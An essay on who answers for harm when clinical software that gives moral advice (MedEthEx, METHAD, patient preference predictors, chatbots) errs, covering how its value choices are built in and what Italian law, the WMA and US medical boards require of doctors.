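# Who is accountable when software that gives moral advice causes harm

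## Software that gives moral advice, and what it means to answer for harm

Hospital staff regularly face questions that medical knowledge cannot settle. For example, a patient may refuse treatment that would save her life, or a man may arrive unconscious when nobody knows whether he would have wanted surgery. Clinicians have long worked through such questions with colleagues, families and ethics committees. For about twenty years, researchers have also built software meant to help, and now any clinician with a phone can ask a chatbot.

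An ethical engine is software that outputs a moral evaluation or recommendation, or a score that settles a moral question such as who gets treated first, however the product is labeled. Software that ranks patients for a transplant using kidney function, age and expected survival is an ethical engine, unlike software that only measures kidney function. The developers may think of the ranking as statistics, but they can't write it without deciding how much age ought to count.

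People can act on moral advice that is wrong. Suppose a competent adult refuses life-saving treatment, a moral-advice engine favours treating her anyway, and the clinician follows its advice. The treatment saves her life, against her clearly stated will. This is the refusal case, which will come up often. The clinician treated her, the developer built the engine's priorities into it, and the hospital adopted it. Any of them might have to answer for what happened, though possibly nobody fairly can. Much depends on what sort of software it was.

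### Four kinds of engine, and who uses them

The oldest kind applies explicit rules. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early example, MedEthEx, built by an ethicist and two computer scientists. They had started with a cruder program that did utilitarian arithmetic. For each person an action would affect, the user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from +2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied each pair, added up the products and picked the action with the highest total. The team moved on from this method because killing one person to save five can get the highest total.

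MedEthEx deals with one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In one of the team's examples, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm, since he will probably die, and +2 for autonomy, since the choice is fully his own. The team took from ethicists the view that accepting is the correct answer. A learning algorithm needed only four cases with known answers to extract a general rule, which then covered the rest of the 18 cases the scheme allows. MedEthEx doesn't quite fit its category, because its rule is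 explicit enough for a philosopher to read and object to, but was learned from examples rather than written by hand.

MedEthEx could not have produced the refusal case, because its designers did not include forced treatment among its options. Its mistakes would instead be advising a doctor to press again a patient whose mind is made up, or to accept a refusal that came from pain or pressure.

Other advisers rely more on cases. Their developers start with decided cases and adjust the software until its outputs match the experts' verdicts, as Meier and colleagues did with METHAD, a 2022 proof of concept. In the preface to their collection *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), van Rysewyk and Pontier describe their own hybrid, which combined case-based reasoning with utilitarian and duty-based ethics and matched what medical professionals did in six clinical simulations. That is a small number of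 simulations, and the match shows only that the machine agrees with the professionals, which is useful if they were right. These are research systems, and Bioethics Today's *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents* still describes AI advisers that give clinical ethicists a second opinion as a future development.

A preference predictor has the narrower job of estimating what treatment a patient who cannot speak for themselves would have chosen. This is in a sense a question of fact, but many people hold that a relative deciding for an incapacitated patient should decide as the patient would have. For anyone who accepts that standard, the prediction comes close to settling what ought to be done. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people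 about hypothetical treatments, finding how the answers vary with traits such as age, education and religion, and using those patterns to predict what a given patient would want.

Critics replied that a guess from a person's demographic group does not respect that person. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Rid and Wendler have since joined Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) in defending a version that would fine-tune a language model on data about the individual patient. As of April 2026 the team had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype, but simpler ones exist. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* presents a first proof of concept with survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in workshops train an AI agent to speak for them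 about future care. The participants agreed with their agents 86.7% of the time. Unlike an unconscious patient, they could say whether the agent had got them right.

It is unclear whether any hospital has begun using a preference predictor. Unger (2026), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a six-month pilot in four hospitals of a language model that is easy to mistake for one. The model flags notes in which clinicians have recorded a patient's goals of care. It found about 15 notes a week that the older method would have missed. Because it finds wishes already on record and does not predict unrecorded ones, it is not an ethical engine.

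The last of the four kinds is the general chatbot, the only one already available to every clinician. ChatGPT and Gemini were not built to be medical ethicists, but they will readily discuss moral problems. In BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026), a writer who lectures to practising clinicians gave three chatbots a test on professional boundaries. ChatGPT and Claude scored 22 out of 22, and DeepSeek scored 21. The writer already recommends ChatGPT in those lectures as a legitimate source of help. However, a test with an answer key favours questions on which the profession already agrees.

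Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, is less happy. He told Kusterbeck (2024), in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, that clinicians might use AI to avoid an ethics consultation, partly because software is less likely to challenge them. When he tried cases on Gemini, its answers became less certain as he added detail, and it recommended an ethics consultation for every case. That was two years ago, and current models may well give less cautious answers.

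It is not known how often clinicians ask chatbots moral questions. The American Medical Association polled nearly 1,700 physicians in early 2026, and according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 81% of them used AI at work and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) instead gives 81% as the share whose organisation uses AI and 72% as the share with at least one known use of their own. On either reading, most doctors have access to an AI tool, but neither figure measures how many have asked one a moral question.

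### Blame, explanation and payment

People who ask who should "answer for" a harm may be asking about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. Moral responsibility means that it is appropriate to praise or blame someone for an action or outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it.

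The literature uses "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" inconsistently. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) treats moral responsibility and moral accountability as the same thing but separates them from legal liability, because either can exist without the other. *Black-box AI in Medicine* (Mishra) finds several ideas within "accountability", including responsibility, desirable conduct and redress. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap, where no human actor deserves the blame, from a liability gap, where the injured person bears the loss. Compensating the injured person can close the liability gap while leaving the responsibility gap open.

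An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A hospital runs an engine that reads patients' records and recommends whether to go ahead with treatment. A man comes in unconscious and bleeding. A year earlier he had signed a refusal of blood transfusions, but a technician merging two databases skipped a check and lost the document. The engine recommends transfusion, and the doctor looks through the record, finds nothing against it and gives the blood. The man recovers and is appalled that he was given a transfusion.

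If anyone deserves blame here, it is the technician. The patient will want an explanation from the doctor, though, and he is entitled to one even if she did everything properly. If local law makes hospitals pay for lost records without proof of carelessness, the hospital must pay, even though its managers may have done nothing wrong either. Conversely, a doctor who approves an engine's recommendation without reading it has done something blameworthy, but if by luck no harm results, she owes no compensation.

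### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blaming someone, and Habli and colleagues trace both back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person had control over the decision or action. A surgeon whose hand slips in an earthquake doesn't deserve blame, but someone who loses control through recklessness isn't excused. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that the person understood well enough what they were doing and what would probably follow. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial doesn't deserve blame, but someone whose ignorance comes from negligence isn't excused.

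Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to the AI Clinician, a system that researchers at Imperial College London built to recommend treatment for sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the balance between the two. The AI Clinician reads 48 features from a patient's electronic record and recommends a dose range for each treatment in every four-hour window. It learned from the records of past patients, with avoiding death as its goal. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the researchers were still testing it on old data, and no one had yet treated a patient on its advice.

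A doctor using such a tool makes the final decision, and Habli and colleagues grant that she meets both conditions for that decision, but they call this only half of the picture. She has left the interpretation of the data to the software and cannot change how it does this. The developers could not model every part of intensive care, so they left things out. For instance, some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, and the system might recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient is waterlogged. A doctor might also ignore a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software treats it as accurate. And because the model uses only the patient's present state, it can recommend sudden changes of dose that go against normal practice.

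Knowledge is also limited. Clinicians treat sepsis in different ways and best practice keeps changing, so it is hard to establish what the right answer would have been. Many of the system's outputs are opaque even to its designers.

Habli and colleagues argue that giving the doctor the final say doesn't solve these problems. Either she takes the time to form her own opinion, and the tool adds little, or she accepts the advice blindly, and her control and knowledge get weaker still. This seems to me too stark, since a doctor could accept the routine recommendations and check the surprising ones. But that works only if the bad recommendations look surprising, and nothing guarantees that they will. Habli and colleagues conclude that none of the people involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for being morally responsible for the system's decisions. They want developers and safety engineers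 to be included in the assessment alongside clinicians, and they think our idea of moral responsibility needs revising.

The AI Clinician recommends doses, and its recommendations contain no explicit moral judgments, so the lesson applies to ethical engines only with changes. To understand an ethical engine's advice, a clinician needs some idea of which values it favours and how strongly, as well as how it interprets the data. Even the sepsis tool has a value built in, since it aims to avoid death, which the patient in the refusal case does not put first. But some ethical engines are far easier to understand than the sepsis tool. Anyone can inspect the rule MedEthEx applies, while neither the doctor nor the developer can do anything similar with a language model.

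### Developer, deployer and clinician

The developer is the person or company that designs, trains or sells the software. Developers control the goal, the training cases and the list of options the software can recommend. The MedEthEx team, for example, left forced treatment off that list. Developers know, or could find out, what they designed the software to favour, but they do not know the patient, and they know the ward only through the data they had.

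The deployer is the organisation that puts the software into use, usually a hospital or health system. It decides which product to buy, which staff must consult it and how much time they have to think about the answer. Habli and colleagues mention workload and growing reliance on automation as influences on whether a clinician follows a recommendation, and the hospital has more control over both than the clinician does. The hospital is also well placed to see patterns because it receives complaints and incident reports from many wards. It typically knows only what the developer has disclosed about how the software works.

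The clinician controls what finally happens to the patient. With an adviser like MedEthEx, she also controls part of the input, because the program depends on her judgement of how serious the harm would be and whether the refusal is fully the patient's own. She is the only person in the chain who can ask the patient the reason for the refusal. But she usually cannot trace how the program reached its recommendation or change the priorities behind it.

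Chatbots fit this arrangement badly. When a doctor describes a dilemma to ChatGPT on her own phone, no hospital has chosen the software, and quite possibly nobody at the hospital knows she is using it. In Kusterbeck's article, Klugman advises consulting AI on ethics only where hospital policy allows it, and asking for a policy where there is none. A doctor who goes ahead without one takes on the deployer's choices herself, usually without being able to see, as a deployer could, how the tool has performed for other users.

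## How moral choices are built into the software

Other people have made most of the moral choices behind an ethical engine's advice before a clinician reads it. METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) is a useful example because its designers explained nearly all of their moral choices. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, which advises whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. The designers built it at the Technical University of Munich and did not intend this version for use on patients.

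### Three principles and twenty questions

The team first needed a moral theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, on rules or on the character of the person acting, so the team chose principlism, a less ambitious approach that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress introduced in 1979. Clinicians who use it weigh four principles: beneficence (promote the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (do no harm), respect for autonomy, and justice (share resources fairly). Many clinical ethicists already work this way, and the principles are easier to turn into numbers because the same ones come up in very different cases.

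In principlism, each principle is binding unless it conflicts with a weightier one, and people judge which is weightier case by case. Software needs the weights before it advises on its first patient, so somebody has to supply either the weights or examples from which to derive them.

The team left out justice because theories of fair distribution conflict and health systems have different priorities. By the team's account, Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most benefit from its budget, while American health care has traditionally stressed individual freedom. Rather than take sides, the team had METHAD consider only the individual patient and left the user to decide whether a treatment costs too much. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reply in *Automating Justice* that developers cannot avoid justice, because any such tool would operate in a health system that is already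 unequal. They are right that leaving justice out is also a moral choice, but how much it matters depends on the case. It matters when two patients need the last intensive-care bed, since METHAD could recommend treatment for both, but fairness to other patients is barely relevant when a competent patient refuses a transfusion.

The user then answers twenty questions. Some cover how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely each gain is, what harm the treatment could do, and how willing the patient is to risk that harm. A slider records whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life. Other questions cover the patient's age and capacity to decide, any advance directive (a document recording a person's treatment wishes in case they later cannot express them), and how well a relative deciding on the patient's behalf knows those wishes. If nobody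 knows what the patient wanted, METHAD is supposed to rely on benefit and harm alone.

Clinicians normally judge a patient either capable of deciding or not. The form also offers "marginally" and "moderately" capable, which the team added as an experiment so that the wishes of people with partial capacity would still count. But a doctor who thinks nobody in their right mind would refuse a treatment might mark a patient who refuses it as "moderately capable", which reduces the weight of the refusal before the calculation begins. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object more generally that many of the inputs are subjective, so the same patient could get different advice depending on who fills in the form.

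### How the answers become a number

METHAD combines the answers in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted one-way connections. Its map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult, and others for concepts such as autonomy. A high value in one node raises the value of the next if the connection's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which to connect.

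Meier and colleagues preferred this design to a deep neural network because people can read the meaning of every node and the map can learn from few examples. They also considered explicit rules like those in MedEthEx, but thought that so many interacting factors would require a very long and convoluted list of them.

At each step, every node multiplies the values of the nodes feeding into it by the weights of their connections, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Meier and colleagues describe this in words, which match the standard formula that Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2021), in *FCMpy*, give for such maps:

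new value = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the current values of the nodes feeding in, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and λ is a positive number that sets how steeply f rises. A total of zero gives 0.5. The steps repeat until the values settle. The final node's value is then the advice, from 0 (strongly against treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The team counted a value of 0.5 or higher as a recommendation to treat.

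Changing one weight in a map can reverse its advice, as an example with three nodes and invented weights shows. Benefit and Refusal both feed into Treat. Benefit is fixed at 1 because the treatment would almost certainly save the patient, and Refusal is fixed at 1 because the patient has competently refused it. λ is also 1. If the weight from Benefit is +0.8 and the weight from Refusal is −0.6, the total is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and f(0.2) is about 0.55, so the advice is to treat. If the weight from Refusal is −0.9 instead, with the same patient and the same medical facts, the total is −0.1 and f(−0.1) is about 0.48, so the advice is not to treat.

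The form of the calculation limits what the weights can express. Most ethicists hold that a competent patient's refusal should be decisive however great the benefit of treatment. A weighted sum cannot express that rule. It can only give refusal a weight large enough to win in the cases that come up. Weights in a standard map lie between −1 and 1, so if the invented map gave Benefit a weight of +1, even a weight of −1 for Refusal would only bring the output down to 0.5, which still counts as a recommendation to treat. Nápoles, Vanhoenshoven and Vanhoof (2018), in *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning*, prove that bounded weights confine each node to a limited range of values, whatever the inputs. METHAD has more nodes, and so more routes by which a refusal can affect the result, but it has the same difficulty expressing a veto as a weight.

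Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, finds the cut-off arbitrary, and Coin and Dubljević complain that without a neutral midpoint the results lean towards intervention. Exact ties must be rare, so the rule for ties can't do much harm by itself. The larger problem is that 0.51 and 0.99 both count as approval. Meier and colleagues point out that METHAD reports the decimal, so a clinician can see when a case is borderline. This is a fair answer as long as the hospital's screen shows the decimal and not just the word "recommended". A hospital could also have the program give no advice between, say, 0.4 and 0.6, though someone would have to choose the width of that band.

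Coin and Dubljević give another explanation for the lean towards treatment, and it seems to me more serious. Beneficence and non-maleficence both concern outcomes, so METHAD in effect counts outcomes twice and autonomy once. If we add a node for low risk, with a value of 1 and a weight of +0.3, to the version of the invented map that advised against treatment, the total rises from −0.1 to 0.2 and the advice switches back to treatment.

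### Whose answers the software learned

The team used a genetic algorithm to set the 54 weights rather than setting them by hand. The algorithm starts with many random sets of weights. It keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the answers the team has supplied, combines them into new sets and makes occasional random changes. It repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving.

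For those answers, the team used 69 cases of the sort that hospitals bring before clinical ethics committees. It took them from seven published casebooks to avoid copying the habits of its own hospital. The team generally used the solution a book suggested, and if there was none, its own ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide. It had rejected court rulings as a source because what is legal is not always ethical, and surveys of the public because a survey can't convey enough detail about each case.

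METHAD learned to predict what committees would recommend, whether or not the committees were right. The choice of cases also matters. IEAI's *METHAD*, a project outline from the Munich institute that funded the work, describes a plan to use realistic situations with "a common understanding about the permissible resolutions". That is a sensible place to start, but clinicians need less advice on such cases.

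To test the program, the team trained it on two thirds of the cases and tried it on the rest. They did this for three different splits of the cases and trained ten versions on each split, because the genetic algorithm relies partly on chance. On average, METHAD agreed with the textbooks and the team's ethicists in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. Random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, calls 75% a good result for a pilot study but says clinical use would require much higher agreement.

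METHAD's test results varied widely by type of case. Agreement was only 27% for mental health (three cases), 60% for requests for futile treatment (nine cases) and 68% for pregnancy, abortion and the beginning of life (eight cases). The mental health figure means little with so few cases. But a hospital that saw only the overall figure would not know that METHAD did little better than chance on futile treatment.

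Agreement is also a rough measure. A score of 0.45 from METHAD counted as an error when the ethicists' answer was 0.6, but a score of 0.55 counted as a success when their answer was 1.0. The same ethicists also helped supply the answers for both training and testing, so if they had a blind spot, METHAD could reproduce it and still score well.

### Why METHAD favoured treating people who had refused

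Early on, when a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, METHAD's score for treating the patient anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. Not every such error would reverse the advice. If the ethicists' answer was 0.1, an error of 0.3 gives 0.4, which is still advice not to treat, but an error of 0.5 gives 0.6, which is advice to treat.

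Nobody had instructed the program to override patients. In most of the training cases, the right answer was a treatment with large benefits and small risks, and Meier explains that patients usually want such treatments. Respecting autonomy and providing benefit therefore nearly always led to the same answer. In the invented map, Refusal is 0 when a patient wants the treatment, and 0 multiplied by any weight is 0. A thousand such cases would fit equally well whether the weight from Refusal was −0.1 or −0.9. The algorithm can learn how much a refusal should count only from cases in which patients refuse, and there were too few of them.

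The team corrected the problem by adding variations of its cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. In one example that Meier and colleagues published afterwards, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's output first rises sharply because of the large medical benefit, then falls as the effect of the refusal spreads through the map, and the final advice is not to treat. The researchers give no before-and-after figures for these cases alone. In the overall results, the eleven cases of refused treatment did better than any other category, with 92% agreement in testing.

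The correction worked because the team already knew the right answer. Meier and colleagues note that the law protects a competent patient's right to refuse, and most ethicists agree, so an output in favour of treatment was plainly a mistake. An equally large error about futile treatment would be harder to recognise because there is less agreement about the right answer. After the correction, the weight METHAD gives to a refusal depends partly on how many extra cases the developers chose to add, and no clinician could guess that from the advice.

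The refusal case adds only a few invented details to this. A hospital uses an engine with the same flaw as the early METHAD. A woman of 45 is bleeding internally and has refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons. She is fully competent and understands that she will probably die. Her doctor enters all this accurately, along with her excellent prognosis with a transfusion and its very small risk. Ethicists would have scored the case at 0.1, but the engine gives 0.6, and the screen shows "treatment recommended". The doctor gives her the blood, and she survives.

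### Who made each choice

Many people's decisions went into that 0.6. The table lists the value choices in the order people made them. No hospital in these sources has deployed METHAD, so the entries for the deployer, the person entering data and the clinician come from the invented case.

| Value choice | Who made it | What it did in the refusal case |
|---|---|---|
| Principlism as the moral theory | Developer | Made autonomy one consideration among several |
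| Leaving out justice | Developer | Very little |
| The twenty questions and the grades of capacity | Developer | Limited what the doctor could report about the patient |
| The nodes and their connections | Developer, advised by its ethicists | Set the routes by which her refusal could affect the advice |
| The training cases | Developer, using casebooks | Included too few refusals like hers |
| The right answers to those cases | Casebook authors and the developer's ethicists | Gave the algorithm its target |
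| How many corrective cases to add | Developer | Left the weight of a refusal too low, because nobody had added any |
| Which trained version to release | Developer | Fixed one set of weights for every patient |
| The cut-off of 0.5 | Developer, unless the deployer changed it | Turned 0.6 into a recommendation |
| Buying the engine and choosing when staff use it | Deployer | Applied it to a patient who could speak for herself |
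| Estimates of benefit, risk and capacity | Person entering data | Described her accurately |
| Length against quality of life, and willingness to take risks | Patient, or whoever answers for her | Told the engine something about her values |
| Whether to follow the advice | Clinician | Led to the transfusion |

Most of the developer's choices are encoded defaults, which are value judgements fixed in the software. Unlike a data entry, which affects one patient, a default applies to every later case unless someone notices and changes it. The clinician made only one or two choices, but hers alone could have prevented the transfusion whatever the others had done, so making more choices does not by itself make the developer the main culprit.

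The deployer could have done more than the table suggests. METHAD's design lets people add, remove and alter nodes and connections to suit local laws and customs, so a hospital with the right expertise could give a refusal more weight or have the program stop whenever a competent patient says no. It is harder to notice that such a change is needed. The program can display how much each principle contributed to its advice, but Hildt objects that it leaves concepts such as autonomy poorly defined, so a doctor who sees that autonomy counted for little may not know what the developers meant by the word.

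Nobody could fill in the table as neatly for a chatbot, because a language model has no node for autonomy, and Meier warns that the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT was asked to advise on the case of a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section. By Meier's account, its answer implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was ethically equivalent to overriding it to save the baby. This is close to the mistake METHAD originally made, although the two systems have completely different designs. Newer models may well do better, and chatbots differ from one another.

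### Software that predicts the patient

A preference predictor only estimates what the patient would have chosen, so it needs no theory of how to weigh autonomy against benefit. What the patient would have chosen is a factual question, and the estimate can be wrong just as a weather forecast can. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this question from the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. That claim comes from the law or from the hospital that relies on the prediction.

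Relatives usually have to guess what a patient would want, and their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). In the Swiss study *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could better predict a person's wishes about being resuscitated if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, a second on information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third on richer information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

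This is a modest success, since the best model was still wrong about roughly three people in ten. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how people's preferences divide. If 65% of a population wanted resuscitation, a program that always guessed "yes" would be right 65% of the time without using any information about the individual patient. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, an older model, GPT-4, reached a similar accuracy of about 70% on a different task, predicting people's choices between treatments from a sample of their other choices.

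Software that predicts patients' treatment wishes also has moral defaults built in. A developer who aims for the highest accuracy treats all mistakes alike, although resuscitating someone who did not want it is a very different wrong from letting someone die who wanted to live. Training data can also introduce values. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A predictor trained on such orders could treat a patient's distrust of doctors as a wish for every possible treatment.

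Predictions are also hard to check. As Earp and colleagues point out, the patient can't confirm a prediction at the time and may never recover. Even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Researchers mostly have to ask competent people about imaginary situations and compare their answers with the software's guesses. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives' guesses are just as hard to check, so the fair test is which method does better.

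As of October 2025, 18 years after the first proposal, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor, according to Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) in *Patient preference predictors revisited*. They blame the design, because developers have tried to produce a substitute for an advance directive, with a few broad preferences meant for every setting, while doctors treating a severe brain injury need help with particular decisions as the patient's condition changes.

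The current dispute is about the personalised version, trained on a patient's own emails, posts and other records. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it fails whatever those records contain. If they show what the patient would have wanted, the family and doctors should read them directly, because fine-tuning strips out who the patient was talking to, when, and whether it was a joke. If they show nothing relevant, the model will still answer in the patient's style, but with content drawn from patterns in the general population, and nobody reading the answer could tell the difference.

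Her alternative is software that searches the patient's records and presents relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors then decide what the statements mean.

As some evidence on the other side, Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews with a person predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that this model could read the interviews when it answered, whereas fine-tuning would blend years of messages into the model's weights. This is a good objection to using the study as evidence for fine-tuning, but a weaker one to personalised predictors in general, since a predictor could also search the person's records and read the results when it answers.

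Her argument is weakest where the evidence is partial. Someone may never have mentioned ventilators but have written hundreds of messages about independence, faith and a parent's long illness. No single message settles the question, but together they may make one answer much more likely. A search tool would leave an exhausted family to interpret all the messages, and relatives are already bad at predicting what a patient would want. Researchers could test whether software combines such clues better than families do by studying people who can still say which of them was right.

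The two designs also differ in who interprets what the patient said. With the search tool, the family and doctors do, and they can explain their reading to anyone who asks. The predictor interprets the patient's words itself, and the family may have only its conclusion to go on.

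## The view that the clinician must answer

A doctor who copies a wrong dose out of a textbook has to explain herself to the patient she harmed. The textbook's author may have been careless too, but never examined the patient or agreed to look after him. Many doctors, regulators and lawmakers think the same way about medical software. The developer may have made mistakes, but whoever acts on the software's advice must answer for doing so.

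### A duty that only a person can hold

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view from the nature of medicine. It starts from the work of Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher who held that clinicians publicly promise, when they enter the profession, to use what they know for the good of the sick. Patients have to rely on that promise because illness makes them depend on people who know far more than they do.

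Pellegrino also divided a clinician's judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Scans help clinicians find out what is wrong, and AI can now list what could be done. Deciding what should be done means fitting the evidence to the patient's values and circumstances. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reserve that task for moral agents, who understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility for what they do. They think that AI systems do none of these things and that larger datasets would not change that. Ethical engines advise on what should be done, so the argument applies to them more directly than to a program that reads X-rays.

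The view that the clinician must answer doesn't depend on whether a machine could ever be a moral agent, which philosophers dispute. Patients who want someone to answer for a decision usually want more than an explanation. A chatbot can answer a family's questions at length, but it can't lose a licence or be made to pay damages if its advice turns out to be terrible.

The argument so far does not single out the clinician, because developers and hospital managers are also people and can be responsible even if software cannot. Defenders can reply that only the clinician has made a commitment to this particular patient, and that she is usually the last person who can stop the treatment. They can add that one person's responsibility need not lessen another's. If a pharmacist dispenses ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it without looking at the label, the pharmacist's mistake does not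 make the nurse less careless. The view can therefore hold the clinician responsible without clearing developers or hospitals. In its most defensible form, it holds only that advice from software never removes responsibility from the person who acts on it.

That is a claim about blame and explanation, and it leaves open who should pay compensation.

### The rule in law and in the profession

Italy wrote much of this view into Law 132 of 2025, which came into force on 10 October of that year (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 7 allows AI systems to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but the decision always rests with members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know when AI is in use. Article 10 creates a national AI platform that will offer doctors non-binding suggestions.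 FNOMCeO (2025), the national federation of Italian doctors' professional bodies, repeated in a circular explaining the law that the decision must always be the doctor's.

Article 7 gives the decision to the doctor rather than the machine. A doctor can infer from it that "the computer decided" will be a poor excuse, but not whether she, her hospital or the developer would have to pay for a bad decision. The article also leaves a competent patient free to refuse treatment, whether the doctor or the machine recommends it.

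The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted a similar rule at its assembly in Porto in October 2025. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed doctor to review every AI output before it shapes a patient's care, and to keep final authority over it. Final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician". Yet in the same statement the WMA wants developers, doctors and health care organisations to share accountability in proportion to their roles, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone".

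These two demands would contradict each other if holding one party responsible left less responsibility for the others. Read charitably, the WMA means that a doctor must always be among the people held accountable, but need not be the only one. The word "final" makes this less clear, since a hospital's lawyers could quote it to argue that the doctor alone is accountable.

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) drafts guidance for the boards. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the doctor "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give her own rationale. If she has none, she may have fallen below the standard of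 care (what a reasonable professional would have done in the circumstances), even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should write down why.

The federation doesn't want to ban black-box tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. It expects a doctor who uses one to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. The first demand is hard to meet honestly, because a plausible account of how an opaque program works may be false. The doctor can more reliably explain why the recommendation suits her patient.

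The boards hold the doctor accountable partly because they have no power over anyone else. As the federation points out, they regulate licensed physicians, not tools. The federation also says that hospitals should teach doctors about each tool, show them reports on its performance and review it regularly, and that developers should build tools that boards can audit. But a board cannot discipline a developer who ignores that advice.

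The rule also barely applies to software that acts without a doctor, because then there is no user to hold responsible. The federation set up a workgroup on such tools in May 2026 (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In November it issued a joint report with the American Medical Association (AMA). The two bodies concluded that existing licensing and negligence rules were not designed with AI in mind, according to a Taiwanese news article (葉, *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制*, 2026). John Whyte, who runs the AMA, distinguished automating medical tasks from automating the practice of medicine itself, and wanted doctors to draw the line between them.

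The workgroup planned to publish draft guidance in December 2026 and put it to a vote in April 2027. On 8 December, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported that the federation was pressing for tighter oversight of AI tools that deliver medical services themselves, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription. State boards have not yet decided whether to adopt its recommendations. For doctors who use AI as an adviser, the 2024 policy remains the best guide to what the boards expect.

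The AMA wants doctors to keep their authority without bearing all of the liability. Pierce (2026) reports in *AMA Outlines Shared Liability for AI-Related Patient Harm* that the association would split legal responsibility among physicians, developers and the hospitals that deploy the technology, and would protect physicians who have used a tool as intended. That protection is reasonable when a program misses a tumour no doctor could have seen, but it would be strange for an ethical engine, because a doctor who follows its advice to treat an unwilling patient may be using it as intended.

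### Why some would not delegate the judgement at all

The arguments so far allow a clinician to take moral advice from software as long as she answers for what she does with it. But in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) argue that hospitals should presume against using AI as an ethics consultant, partly because a clinician who defers to it cannot explain her own decision.

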